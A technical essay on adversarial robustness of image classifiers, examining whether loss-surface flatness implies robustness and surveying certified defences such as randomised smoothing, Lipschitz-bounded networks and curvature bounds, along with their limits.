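With a Lipschitz constant of 10, reducing the sharpness from 1,000 to zero adds about 4% to the radius, because nearly all of the limit on the radius comes from the third-order term, which doesn't depend on sharpness.

Walter and colleagues solve for the radius in Proposition 9, but their solution appears to contain an algebraic slip. Dividing aΔ³ + bΔ² = t by a gives the squared term a coefficient of b/a, but the proof uses a/b. The resulting formula has a part proportional to kmL²/κ, which would wrongly make the radius grow without limit as sharpness falls and increase for less smooth feature extractors. Their finite limit for zero sharpness is correct and matches the direct solution. When sharpness is high, the radius shrinks as one over the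 square root of κ, not one over its cube root as they state.

### A missing factor

Proposition 8 has a more serious problem. The weight change ΔWA has length Δ‖W‖, but the proof uses length Δ, so its third-order term is missing a factor of ‖W‖³.

The two-weight model shows that the omission matters. We can treat it as a two-class softmax by giving the second class a logit of zero. If we multiply the model's weights by ten, to (100, −80), and start from (0.5, 0.4), the clean loss is almost exactly zero and κ is 0.0002. Proposition 8 then limits the rise in loss to 0.006 for the move to (0.35, 0.55), but the loss rises by 9.0.

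Restoring the factor ‖W‖³ corrects the inequality but makes the radius at zero sharpness ‖W‖ times smaller. If ‖W‖ is 10, the radius falls from 0.22 to 0.022 when L is 1, and from 0.0022 to 0.00022 when L is 10. Scaling up the last layer is the easiest way to reduce the sharpness to zero, but it therefore also shrinks this radius.

A cruder argument that ignores curvature gives a better guarantee. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits has norm at most √2, so an image change of length ρ cannot raise the loss by more than √2 · ‖W‖ · L · ρ. With the same tolerance and ‖W‖ = 10, this gives radii of 0.16 and 0.016. The Taylor expansion helps explain how flatness relates to robustness, but it does not give a stronger guarantee than the Lipschitz constant alone.

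### What else the bound assumes

Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the bound as a guarantee that is tight in practice. Several of its assumptions are also hard to meet.

Proposition 8 assumes the gradient is zero at the given image, but training only brings the average gradient close to zero. For a single image, the gradient with respect to W is zero only if the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1 (unless all its features are zero), and κ is then zero as well. So the condition that removes the first-order term would also remove the second-order term. At 90% confidence, with two classes, ‖W‖ = 10, and L and F both equal to 1, changing the image by 0.1 could add 0.14 to the loss through the first-order term and 0.09 through the second-order term.

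The inputs must also have a length of at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image can have a length of up to 55, so we would have to divide every value by 55, which shrinks the usual L2 budget of 0.5 to 0.009. On that scale, a radius of 0.22 would more than cover the budget, and 0.0022 would cover a quarter of it. But if a feature extractor has no bias terms and its features have length 1, its Lipschitz constant L is at least 1, and every tenfold increase in L shrinks the radius a hundredfold. Computing L exactly is also NP-hard.

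Walter and colleagues define an adversarial example by how much the loss rises, and they suggest a threshold of ln k for k classes. A loss above ln k guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has less than 1/k of the probability, but the answer can also be wrong at a lower loss. If a ten-class network gives the correct class 40% and another class 45%, it is wrong with a loss of only 0.92, well below ln 10 (about 2.30). To rule out a change of answer, the loss has to stay below ln 2, which reduces Proposition 8's radius at zero sharpness from 0.22 to at most 0.15.

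Finally, flatness is a much better guide to what random noise does to the features than to what an attacker can do. Petzka and colleagues proved their version of the result for the average over all rotations A, where the second-order term is divided by the number of features, m. An attacker chooses the worst rotation, so Walter and colleagues cannot divide by m. With 512 features, their second-order term is 512 times larger.

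### Basins that end at the boundary

Walter and colleagues tested the link between sharpness and loss by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors between 0.25 and 50. As in their gradient-masking experiment, this changes the sharpness but not the predicted labels. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 steps, up to an L2 distance of 0.025, a twentieth of the usual budget. The original network still classified 90.33% of the images correctly. They then measured each scaled network's loss at every point along the attack paths.

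On networks with larger factors, the loss stayed almost constant for longer, forming a "basin" around the image, then rose suddenly at the basin's edge. With a factor of 50, the loss for the example image hardly changed before that edge. The results were similar for three other architectures and on CIFAR-100.

The two-weight model has the same shape. The table shows how far an input at (0.5, 0.4) can move towards the decision boundary before the loss rises by 0.1. The boundary is 0.141 away in every row.

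| Logits multiplied by | Distance before the loss rises by 0.1 | Slope of the loss at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 64 |
| 50 | 0.137 | 320 |

The basin widens until it nearly reaches the decision boundary, but it cannot extend further because the network is wrong beyond the boundary, and a larger factor makes the loss there higher. The experiment therefore confirms that lower sharpness keeps the loss steady over a longer distance, but it does not show that the network's answer stays the same over a longer distance.

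Walter and colleagues also compared different images within one network and found that images with lower sharpness had wider basins, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. This seems like better evidence for flatness because nothing was rescaled, but the margin alone could produce the whole correlation. An image with a large margin tends to be far from the boundary, and it also gets a confident prediction, which lowers its sharpness.

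### Over the ridge and into the valley

A stronger attack moves the image across the decision boundary. Walter and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and measured relative sharpness at each step. On CIFAR-10, the average sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell to almost zero, while the loss kept rising into the tens before levelling off. A loss of 20 means the network assigns the correct class a probability of about two in a billion.

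The formula predicts this path. The image starts where the network is confident in the right answer, crosses a ridge of high curvature where two classes are about equally likely, and reaches a flat region where the network is confident in the wrong class. CIFAR-100 images started in sharper regions, as expected when the network is less sure of its answers, but they also ended in flat ones. In the 2024 experiments, FGSM's single step often left the image on the ridge, which is one reason its mistakes are less confident than PGD's.

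The loss probably levels off because the attack has little room left by the later steps, not because the surface has become flat. Four steps of 2/255 in the same direction use up the whole budget for a colour value, while the loss for the correct label is steep where the model is confidently wrong.

These measurements follow a line through the input space, so they don't show how wide the valley is in other directions. Walter and colleagues call the regions vast, and in the 2024 version they argue that the neighbourhood of such an adversarial example must be full of similar ones. That is plausible, because the Lipschitz argument applies to a wrong answer with a large margin as well as to a right one. Tramèr and colleagues' counts of perpendicular fooling directions are more direct evidence about width.

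### More robust at the same curvature

Adversarial training moves the valleys further away. For the 2024 version, Walter and colleagues trained eight WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, then attacked them with a budget of 12/255. On the networks with training budgets of up to 5/255, the attacked images still crossed the ridge, but they crossed it later in the attack as the training budget grew. On the three most robust networks, they stayed in sharp regions until a longer attack with a budget of 24/255 brought them into flat ones. This shows that the valleys still exist, but it doesn't show that the training failed, because 24/255 is three times the largest training budget.

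The later paper compares a normally trained ResNet with an adversarially trained one. Walter and colleagues had to extend the L2 attack from 0.025 to 0.5 on the robust network to see the same pattern of basins and take-off points, and they describe its basins as about 20 times wider. That factor is also the ratio between the two attack distances, so it is rough. The trace of the Hessian was about 0.6 for the normal network and 1.0 for the robust one.

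This is the paper's clearest evidence against ranking networks by flatness. The robust network was slightly sharper, even though its answers stayed the same over a far larger distance. Walter and colleagues attribute the similar curvature to the robust network's lower confidence. Under the bound, the extra robustness would have to come mainly from a feature extractor whose output changes less when the image changes, but they did not measure the extractor's Lipschitz constant.

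### Can sharpness detect an attack?

If strong attacks end in unusually flat regions, low sharpness could be used to detect attacked images. Walter and colleagues tested this on a WideResNet with a decision stump, a classifier that compares one number with a threshold. It distinguished clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones with 92% or 93% accuracy in each of five splits of the data. They present the result as preliminary and leave a comparison with other detectors to future work.

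The sharpness alarm was not tested against an attacker who knows about it, and such an attacker can easily evade it. On a typical attack path, sharpness starts at the clean image's value, peaks at the boundary and then falls to near zero, passing its starting value again on the way down. An attacker who stops at that point has an image that fools the network and is exactly as sharp as the original, so no sharpness threshold can separate the two. The attack only has to take steps small enough to stop near that point.

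The 2024 version noted that stronger attacks should be easier to detect because they end in flatter regions. That is true of attackers who maximise the loss, but an attacker only needs the classifier to give a wrong answer. The detector might still catch standard attacks run without modification. Even then, an error rate of 8% could mean many false alarms, since almost all the images a deployed classifier receives are clean.

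### Where does "local but not global" come from?

Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies local but not global adversarial robustness. Different evidence supports each part of this claim.

The local half comes from the basin experiment and from Proposition 8 with its missing factor restored. It holds if robustness means that the loss rises slowly, but the rescaled networks show that it fails if robustness means that the answer stays the same over a longer distance.

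The "not global" half doesn't follow from the proposition, which gives an upper limit on the loss only inside some radius. The loss could stay low outside it too. For the networks that Walter and colleagues tested, the attack paths provide the missing evidence, because they show flat regions with wrong answers. The curvature formula alone supports a more general conclusion. It doesn't contain the label, so sharpness can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and any network that gets some inputs wrong can be made flat at those inputs by enlarging its logits.

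The paper also says that the loss must have high curvature away from the data manifold for robustness to extend beyond a local neighbourhood. It doesn't prove this, and none of its experiments measure distance from the manifold. The formula does show that a two-class network cannot go from one confident answer to the other without passing through a point where Σ p(1 − p) is 0.5. So there has to be a ridge somewhere, but it could be close to the data or far away.

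### Would another measure of flatness do better?

Most of the obvious alternative measures of flatness have the same weakness. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) argued that the Hessian's trace, largest eigenvalue and Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) should all shrink as the weights grow and the loss approaches zero, because of the same exponential shrinkage that defeats corrections for the size of the weights. In Granziol's logistic regression on handwritten digits, a penalty on large weights raised accuracy on new images from 93.5% to 94.1% but also made the model sharper, raising the largest eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8.

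*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact trace for convolutional layers, and the same sum of p(1 − p) appears in it. The original measure by Petzka and colleagues is more refined than the simplified version above, because it depends only on the differences between the classes' weights. With two classes it equals

2p(1 − p) · ½‖w₁ − w₂‖² · ‖φ(x)‖²

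where w₁ and w₂ are the two rows of W. This also vanishes when the network is confident. It did predict generalisation better than four other measures across 110 small networks trained on CIFAR-10. But there the researchers measured it on training images whose labels they knew, and their theory assumes that the correct label stays the same around each one. On artificial data where that assumption failed, the correlation disappeared.

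Walter and colleagues try to prove that every measure of this type has the same problem. Their condition is too loose as printed, since it would include the length of the weights alone, which grows with scaling. The argument works for any measure that is at most a fixed power of the weights' length times a positive power of the Hessian's size. They extend the result to several other losses, including squared error on the probabilities. With squared error, the slope also vanishes at a confident mistake, so the wrong region is a plateau.

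They leave open whether label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets such as 90% instead of 100%, is an exception. It is not an exception for cross-entropy, because the target enters the loss only through a term that is linear in the logits, so it drops out of the second derivatives just as yⱼ did. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence, but if the network becomes confident anyway, the curvature still vanishes.

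Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a measure that reacts less to confidence. Their soft rank adds up h/(h + λ) over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian, where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights during training. This roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves by more than λ. If λ is 0.0001, an eigenvalue of 0.18 counts as 0.999 and one of 0.002 as 0.95, but one of 0.000001 counts as only 0.01. So the soft rank is stable until confidence becomes extreme, and then it collapses too. Shoham and colleagues say that it reliably estimates generalisation only for models that are not overly confident, and they do not apply it to adversarial attacks.

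Measuring sharpness in other layers does not help much either. In a ReLU network, the curvature with respect to any one layer's weights comes from the last layer, except at the points where neurons switch on or off. Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness in the last five layers of a WideResNet and found that it rose and fell along the attack path in all of them.

The Hessian of the whole network also contains second derivatives that involve two layers at once. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers, u and v, and a score of uvx. At a confident mistake the loss is about −uvx, so the curvature with respect to u alone and v alone is zero, but the mixed second derivative is −x. The trace is therefore zero and the largest eigenvalue is |x|. At a confident right answer, the trace and the largest eigenvalue are both close to zero. The largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian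 can therefore distinguish confident mistakes from confident right answers, which relative sharpness cannot do. But computing it requires the correct label, which is already enough to check the answer.

Walter and colleagues call for measures that separate the feature extractor's sensitivity from the classifier's confidence. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant of the logits would remove the effect of confidence, but the result would be just as large around a picture of a dog that the network firmly misclassifies as a cat.

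## Can local smoothness be turned into a guarantee?

Researchers can turn local smoothness into a guarantee by proving a limit on how fast a model's output changes at every point within some distance of an input. Measurements at the input, or along the paths an attack took, leave the rest of the surface unchecked. Such proofs exist for large image classifiers, but they cover only small changes to the input. They show that the model's answer stays the same under those changes, but that answer may still be wrong.

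The most direct proof would examine every permitted change to the input, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had scaled beyond about 100,000 activations. Practical methods instead calculate a bound that may understate the network's robustness but never overstates it. If the bound rules out a change of answer within a distance R of the input, R is a certified radius. Otherwise, the network may still be robust there, but we have no proof.

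Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being robust from being provably robust. A linear classifier with small margins is easy to certify but easy to fool. An adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even if no one can prove that it is.

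### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from an existing base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of an image, runs the base classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an L2 norm below

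R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

With two classes, the proof works as follows:

1. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
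2. We know only that the base classifier gives label A to a share p_A of the original cloud. Among all classifiers for which this is true, we look for the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves.
3. That worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, its share of votes for A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability.
4. Label A still wins if this share is above one half, which holds as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

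In the worst case, a shift of 0.25 reduces the share in the example from 99% to 91%, and a shift of 0.5 reduces it to 63%. With the real base classifier, the share may fall far less.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, however jagged its surface, because the smoothness comes from the averaging. Brau and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz bound. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's share of the votes gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ everywhere in the input space.

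The formula also gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the information it uses. For any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares gives a different smoothed answer after the change. Guaranteeing a larger radius would therefore require knowing more about the network than its vote shares.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

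1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for p_A that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,000 of the copies vote for the candidate, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57 instead of 0.58. If all 100,000 agree, the radius is only 0.95, because the sample cannot rule out a small share of dissenting votes. Each noise level therefore has a maximum radius, which rises very slowly with the number of samples.

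Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that even this is too high for security-critical uses. That seems too strict as a general rule, since users can choose a smaller error probability and draw more samples. Computing time is a more serious obstacle, since certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics processor.

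Predicting a label without a radius needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. However, an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can push the vote so close to a tie that a small sample cannot decide it, and the classifier abstains. The certificate guarantees that the ideal smoothed classifier's answer will not change within the radius, but it does not guarantee that a sampled version will give an answer.

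### How much noise?

The noise has to be much larger than the changes it protects against. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, compared with a certified radius of about 0.58. Ordinary networks aren't trained on pictures this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on them. More recent methods first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to predict the noise in a picture, and then apply an ordinary classifier.

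Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, show how the choice of σ affects one such classifier on CIFAR-10.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 4.9% |

Sun and colleagues choose σ separately for each image, because weak noise cannot certify large radii and strong noise hides what is in the picture. An attacker could change the image so that the method picks a different σ, so they choose σ with a second smoothed network and certify that choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities add up. After further training, their classifier had an accuracy of 70.5% without an attack, 45.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0. This is a compromise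 between the rows of the table, and certifying an image takes about 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

### Limiting how far each layer can stretch

A second approach builds the limit into the network. As we saw earlier, if the logits have an L2 Lipschitz constant of L, the margin divided by √2 · L is a certified radius, but multiplying the bounds for AlexNet's layers gave a constant of nearly 800,000. A Lipschitz-bounded network avoids such a large constant by keeping every layer's constant at 1, so that their product is also 1.

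A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and its Lipschitz constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector. Dividing the matrix by this number brings the constant down to 1, but the layer may then shrink most other directions, and after many layers little of the signal is left. Researchers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

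- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the weight matrix W towards an orthogonal one. It rarely gets all the way there, so the constant is only approximately 1.
- The network can store an unrestricted matrix θ and calculate an orthogonal one from it, for example as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. With two rows and columns, this always gives a rotation, whatever numbers training puts into θ.
- Training can start from an orthogonal matrix and take each step along the curved set of orthogonal matrices, so that it never leaves the set.

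The other parts of the network must not stretch distances either. ReLU satisfies this condition, but it discards the size of negative inputs, so many designs sort pairs of values or take absolute values instead. Standard attention, the core operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

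A Lipschitz constant of 1 is useless if the margins are close to zero, so training also has to enlarge the margins. To certify a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, the margin must be at least 0.20. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

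These certificates take one pass through the network and involve no randomness, but an error in the program that calculates them can make them wrong. A common method for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. For the two-weight logistic model, whose true constant is 12.8, an estimate of 10 would certify a radius of 0.18, even though a change of 0.14 flips the answer.

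Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed well within that radius. Rounding can also affect a guarantee. *LipNeXt* trains with low-precision numbers and approximates the matrix exponential, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the whole calculation.

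### Bounding the curvature

A third approach uses the slope at the image together with a limit on how fast the slope can change. The quadratic bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues becomes a proof if we apply it to the gap between two logits instead of the loss, and replace the curvature at the image with a limit K that holds everywhere. If the gap and its gradient norm are both 1, the certified radius is 0.83 when K is 0.5 and 0.27 when K is 20.

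Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, get a certificate from the same kind of limit by solving an optimisation problem. Let f(x) be the correct class's logit minus another class's logit, so that the boundary between them is where f is zero. For an image x₀ and any number η, they minimise

½‖x − x₀‖² + η · f(x)

over all inputs x. On the boundary the second term vanishes, which leaves half the squared distance from x₀. The minimum over all inputs therefore cannot be more than half the squared distance to the nearest boundary point, and this gives a certified radius.

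Finding that minimum is usually as hard as finding the best attack. But if every eigenvalue of f's Hessian lies between −K and K, the expression is convex whenever η is between −1/K and 1/K. Gradient steps then reach the true minimum because there are no false ones. The last step is to pick the η that gives the largest radius. If the solution lies on the boundary, it is the closest adversarial example, and the certificate is exact. On handwritten digits, this happened for 44% of images with a two-layer network and 20% with a four-layer one.

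To find K, Singla and Feizi write out the Hessian. In a two-layer network, only the second derivative of the activation function depends on the input, and for a smooth activation such as softplus it stays between 0 and ¼. Taking the worst value for each neuron gives a bound that holds for all inputs. For deeper networks, they multiply bounds for each layer, so the overall bound quickly becomes too large.

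Adding K to the training loss raised a four-layer network's average certified radius from 0.005 to 1.05 and lowered clean accuracy by only one percentage point. When Singla and Feizi also used adversarial training, they certified 69.8% of digits at a radius of 1.58 with a two-layer network, but only 53.2% with a four-layer network.

The main comparisons cover only handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, because shallow fully connected networks do poorly on photographs. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extended such bounds to a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but that network classified only about half the test images correctly. The paper also used its curvature bound to prove that an attack of a given size must succeed on about 150 of the 5,000 correctly classified images. Curvature certificates make good use of the slope at the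 image, but so far they have not scaled as well as the other two approaches.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved a form of smoothing that uses a diffusion model to remove noise from images. The model's estimate of the noise is never perfect, so the cleaned image differs from the original. They searched for noise that makes this difference as damaging as possible and trained the classifier on the resulting cleaned images. The table compares their classifiers with the Lipschitz-bounded networks of Hu and colleagues. All radii are in the L2 norm.

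| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz-bounded, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 69.6% (0.25), 62.8% (0.5), 46.6% (1.0) |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz-bounded, trained for small radii | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz-bounded, trained for large radii | 41.0% | 22.4% (1.0) |
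| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 79% | 74% (0.5), 64% (1.0), 56% (1.5) |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 68% | 40% (2.0), 29% (3.0) |

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Progress since then is large, but the new ImageNet smoothing figures come from only 100 pictures, so each could easily be off by several points. The CIFAR-10 smoothing figures come from 500 pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues list a 2019 smoothing method that still does better at radii of 0.25 (74.9%) and 0.5 (63.4%).

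Extra data accounts for much of the Lipschitz-bounded networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues added diffusion-generated images to the training set of a 256-million-parameter network, certified accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 0.14 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at a radius of 0.42.

### Why certified figures are lower

The 75.28% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so we can't compare it directly with the L2 figures above. But that budget allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so any L2 certificate for a larger radius also covers the L-infinity attack. Sun and colleagues certify 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75. That means 8.8% are proved robust at the same L-infinity budget, compared with the 75.28% on the leaderboard that withstood the attacks researchers tried.

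The results look even worse on ImageNet, where the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of 6.1. With σ = 1.0 and the 10,000 samples that Hedayatnia and colleagues used, smoothing cannot certify an L2 radius above 3.2, so the certified accuracy at that budget is zero. By comparison, the larger Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 59.6%.

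Much of this gap comes from the shape of the guarantee. A certificate for an L2 ball of radius 1.74 has to cover changes that take three colour values all the way from 0 to 1, which an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot make. But an attacker who spreads the radius of 0.58 from the worked example evenly over an ImageNet picture can change each value by only 0.0015. That is less than half of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, and a twentieth of the 0.031 that a budget of 8/255 allows.

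The proofs are also conservative. Smoothing proofs assume the worst base classifier that fits the votes, and a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space may be larger than the slope around a particular image. Certifiable networks are usually less accurate even without an attack. The Lipschitz-bounded ImageNet network for large radii has a clean accuracy of 41%, whereas the adversarially trained Swin Transformer in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison has 77%. Some of the gap could also come from adversarial examples that no attack has found, but nobody yet knows how much.

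### Beyond the certified ball

The shape of the certified region depends on the noise used for smoothing. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with noise that is stronger in some directions than others, which certifies stretched regions instead of round ones. Someone still has to choose the shape in advance, and rotations and stickers can fall well outside the certified region.

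Certified accuracy describes only the test images, and the balls around them cover almost none of the space of possible images. But anyone can compute a new certificate for any image that arrives, because the calculation doesn't need the correct label. If the certified radius of a received image is 0.5, an attacker who moved it by less than 0.5 has not changed the classifier's answer. The certificate cannot show that the answer was right, however. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

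An attacker can use certificates to improve an attack. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) runs Cohen and colleagues' procedure on images that already fool a smoothed classifier. This gives a ball around each image in which every image provably gets the same wrong label, and the paper uses the ball's radius to measure the attack's strength. The adversarial regions described in earlier sections can therefore contain areas where the wrong label is certified.

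### Certifying doubt

An input far from all the data may not belong to any class, so a guarantee that the predicted label stays constant there has little value. A guarantee of low confidence would be more useful, because a system could then reject the input or pass it to a person. This guarantee is impossible for ordinary ReLU networks, since Hein and colleagues proved that these networks assign almost 100% confidence to some class far enough from the data.

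*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), by Meinke and Hein, adds two density estimates to the classifier. One describes how common an input is among familiar images, and the other how common it is among unfamiliar ones, such as a broad collection of other pictures or pure noise. Together they give the probability q that the input is familiar. If unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to belong to each of K classes, the probability of a class is

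q · (the classifier's probability) + (1 − q) / K

The result cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K, however certain the classifier is. With ten classes and q = 0.01, the limit is 10.9%, just above the 10% of a uniform guess. To guarantee low confidence throughout a region, we only have to show that q is small there. This is much easier than analysing a deep network if the density estimates are simple formulas that decrease with distance from the training images.

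Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) pursued the same aim without density estimates. They calculated an upper bound on a network's confidence throughout a small L-infinity ball around an unfamiliar image.

The density method covers the distant parts of the input space that certified balls around test images miss. It does little against ordinary adversarial examples, because a photograph changed by 8/255 is still so close to the original that a simple density estimate will probably place it within the data distribution. Neither guarantee covers inputs that are too far from any test image to fall within a certified radius but close enough to the data for the network to remain confident.

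## Can a classifier be smoothed further without losing what it must detect?

A classifier can be smoothed further only up to a point. Stronger smoothing and larger certified balls cover more inputs, but eventually they include inputs whose true class has changed, where a model that keeps its answer is wrong. Fitting noisy data smoothly also takes a larger model than fitting them with a less smooth function. For some kinds of data, no classifier can be robust at all. Robust classifiers probably do exist for photographs, but no known efficient method is guaranteed to find one.

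### Changes that a model should notice

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the true class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described the reverse case, invariance-based adversarial examples, where the true class changes and the model's answer stays the same.

One ImageNet network can run backwards, from its internal values to a picture. Only 1,000 of those values, the logits, affect the classification. Combining the logits of one picture with all the other values of a second, then running the network backwards, produced a new picture that looked like the second. The network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first picture. A gradient attack had much the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

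These networks were not trained for robustness and the changes had no size limit, so the experiment does not show that smoothing makes the problem worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that it can. Their extreme case is the constant classifier described earlier, which misses every real change. A milder case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white. This step removes most small perturbations, but it can also make a picture people read as a 4 identical to one they read as a 1.

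### Forty people and a hundred digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST. For each of 100 test images, they found the closest training image from another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the test image towards it without using a model. One version of the attack changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 of the 784 on average when it succeeded. The others could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 of its range.

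Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, and half of the digits were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The last two columns show how often a network's label matched the new label when an attack succeeded.

| Change to the image | Attacks that succeeded | Undefended network agrees | Network adversarially trained at 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
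| Few pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Only the middle row matches the robust network's training budget, and it covers 21 images. But every robust model Tramèr and colleagues tested showed the same pattern, and agreement with people fell as the training budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. Rotating and shifting the images during training helped, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

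### When a certificate guarantees a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues (2019) had proved that one of the models correctly classifies at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the automatic attack had altered by 0.4, this model gave the original label for 96%, but its label matched people's for only 63%. Tramèr and colleagues also altered 50 images by hand, and the model's label matched people's for 12% of these.

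The proof is correct, but people saw a new digit in 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones. A model that never changed its answer would therefore score about 63% on the first set and 12% on the second.

Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest input with a different true class. If the certified radius is larger than ε*, the model is guaranteed to give that input the original image's label, which is wrong. If the radius is smaller than ε*, a harmless change longer than the radius may still alter the model's answer. In the usual norms, some harmless changes are longer than the shortest change that alters the true class, so no radius prevents both errors. A distance measure that allowed this would have to place every input of the same class closer to the image than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure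 is as hard as solving the classification task.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains few ambiguous digits. The number of bright pixels, for instance, helps identify an 8 in MNIST and hardly changes under small perturbations, but it doesn't make a digit an 8. The gap between classes in a dataset can also be wider than the gap between the classes themselves. Yang and colleagues found that training images of different classes were at least 0.737 apart, more than twice the radius of 0.3, yet people saw a different digit in a fifth of the images altered by 0.3.

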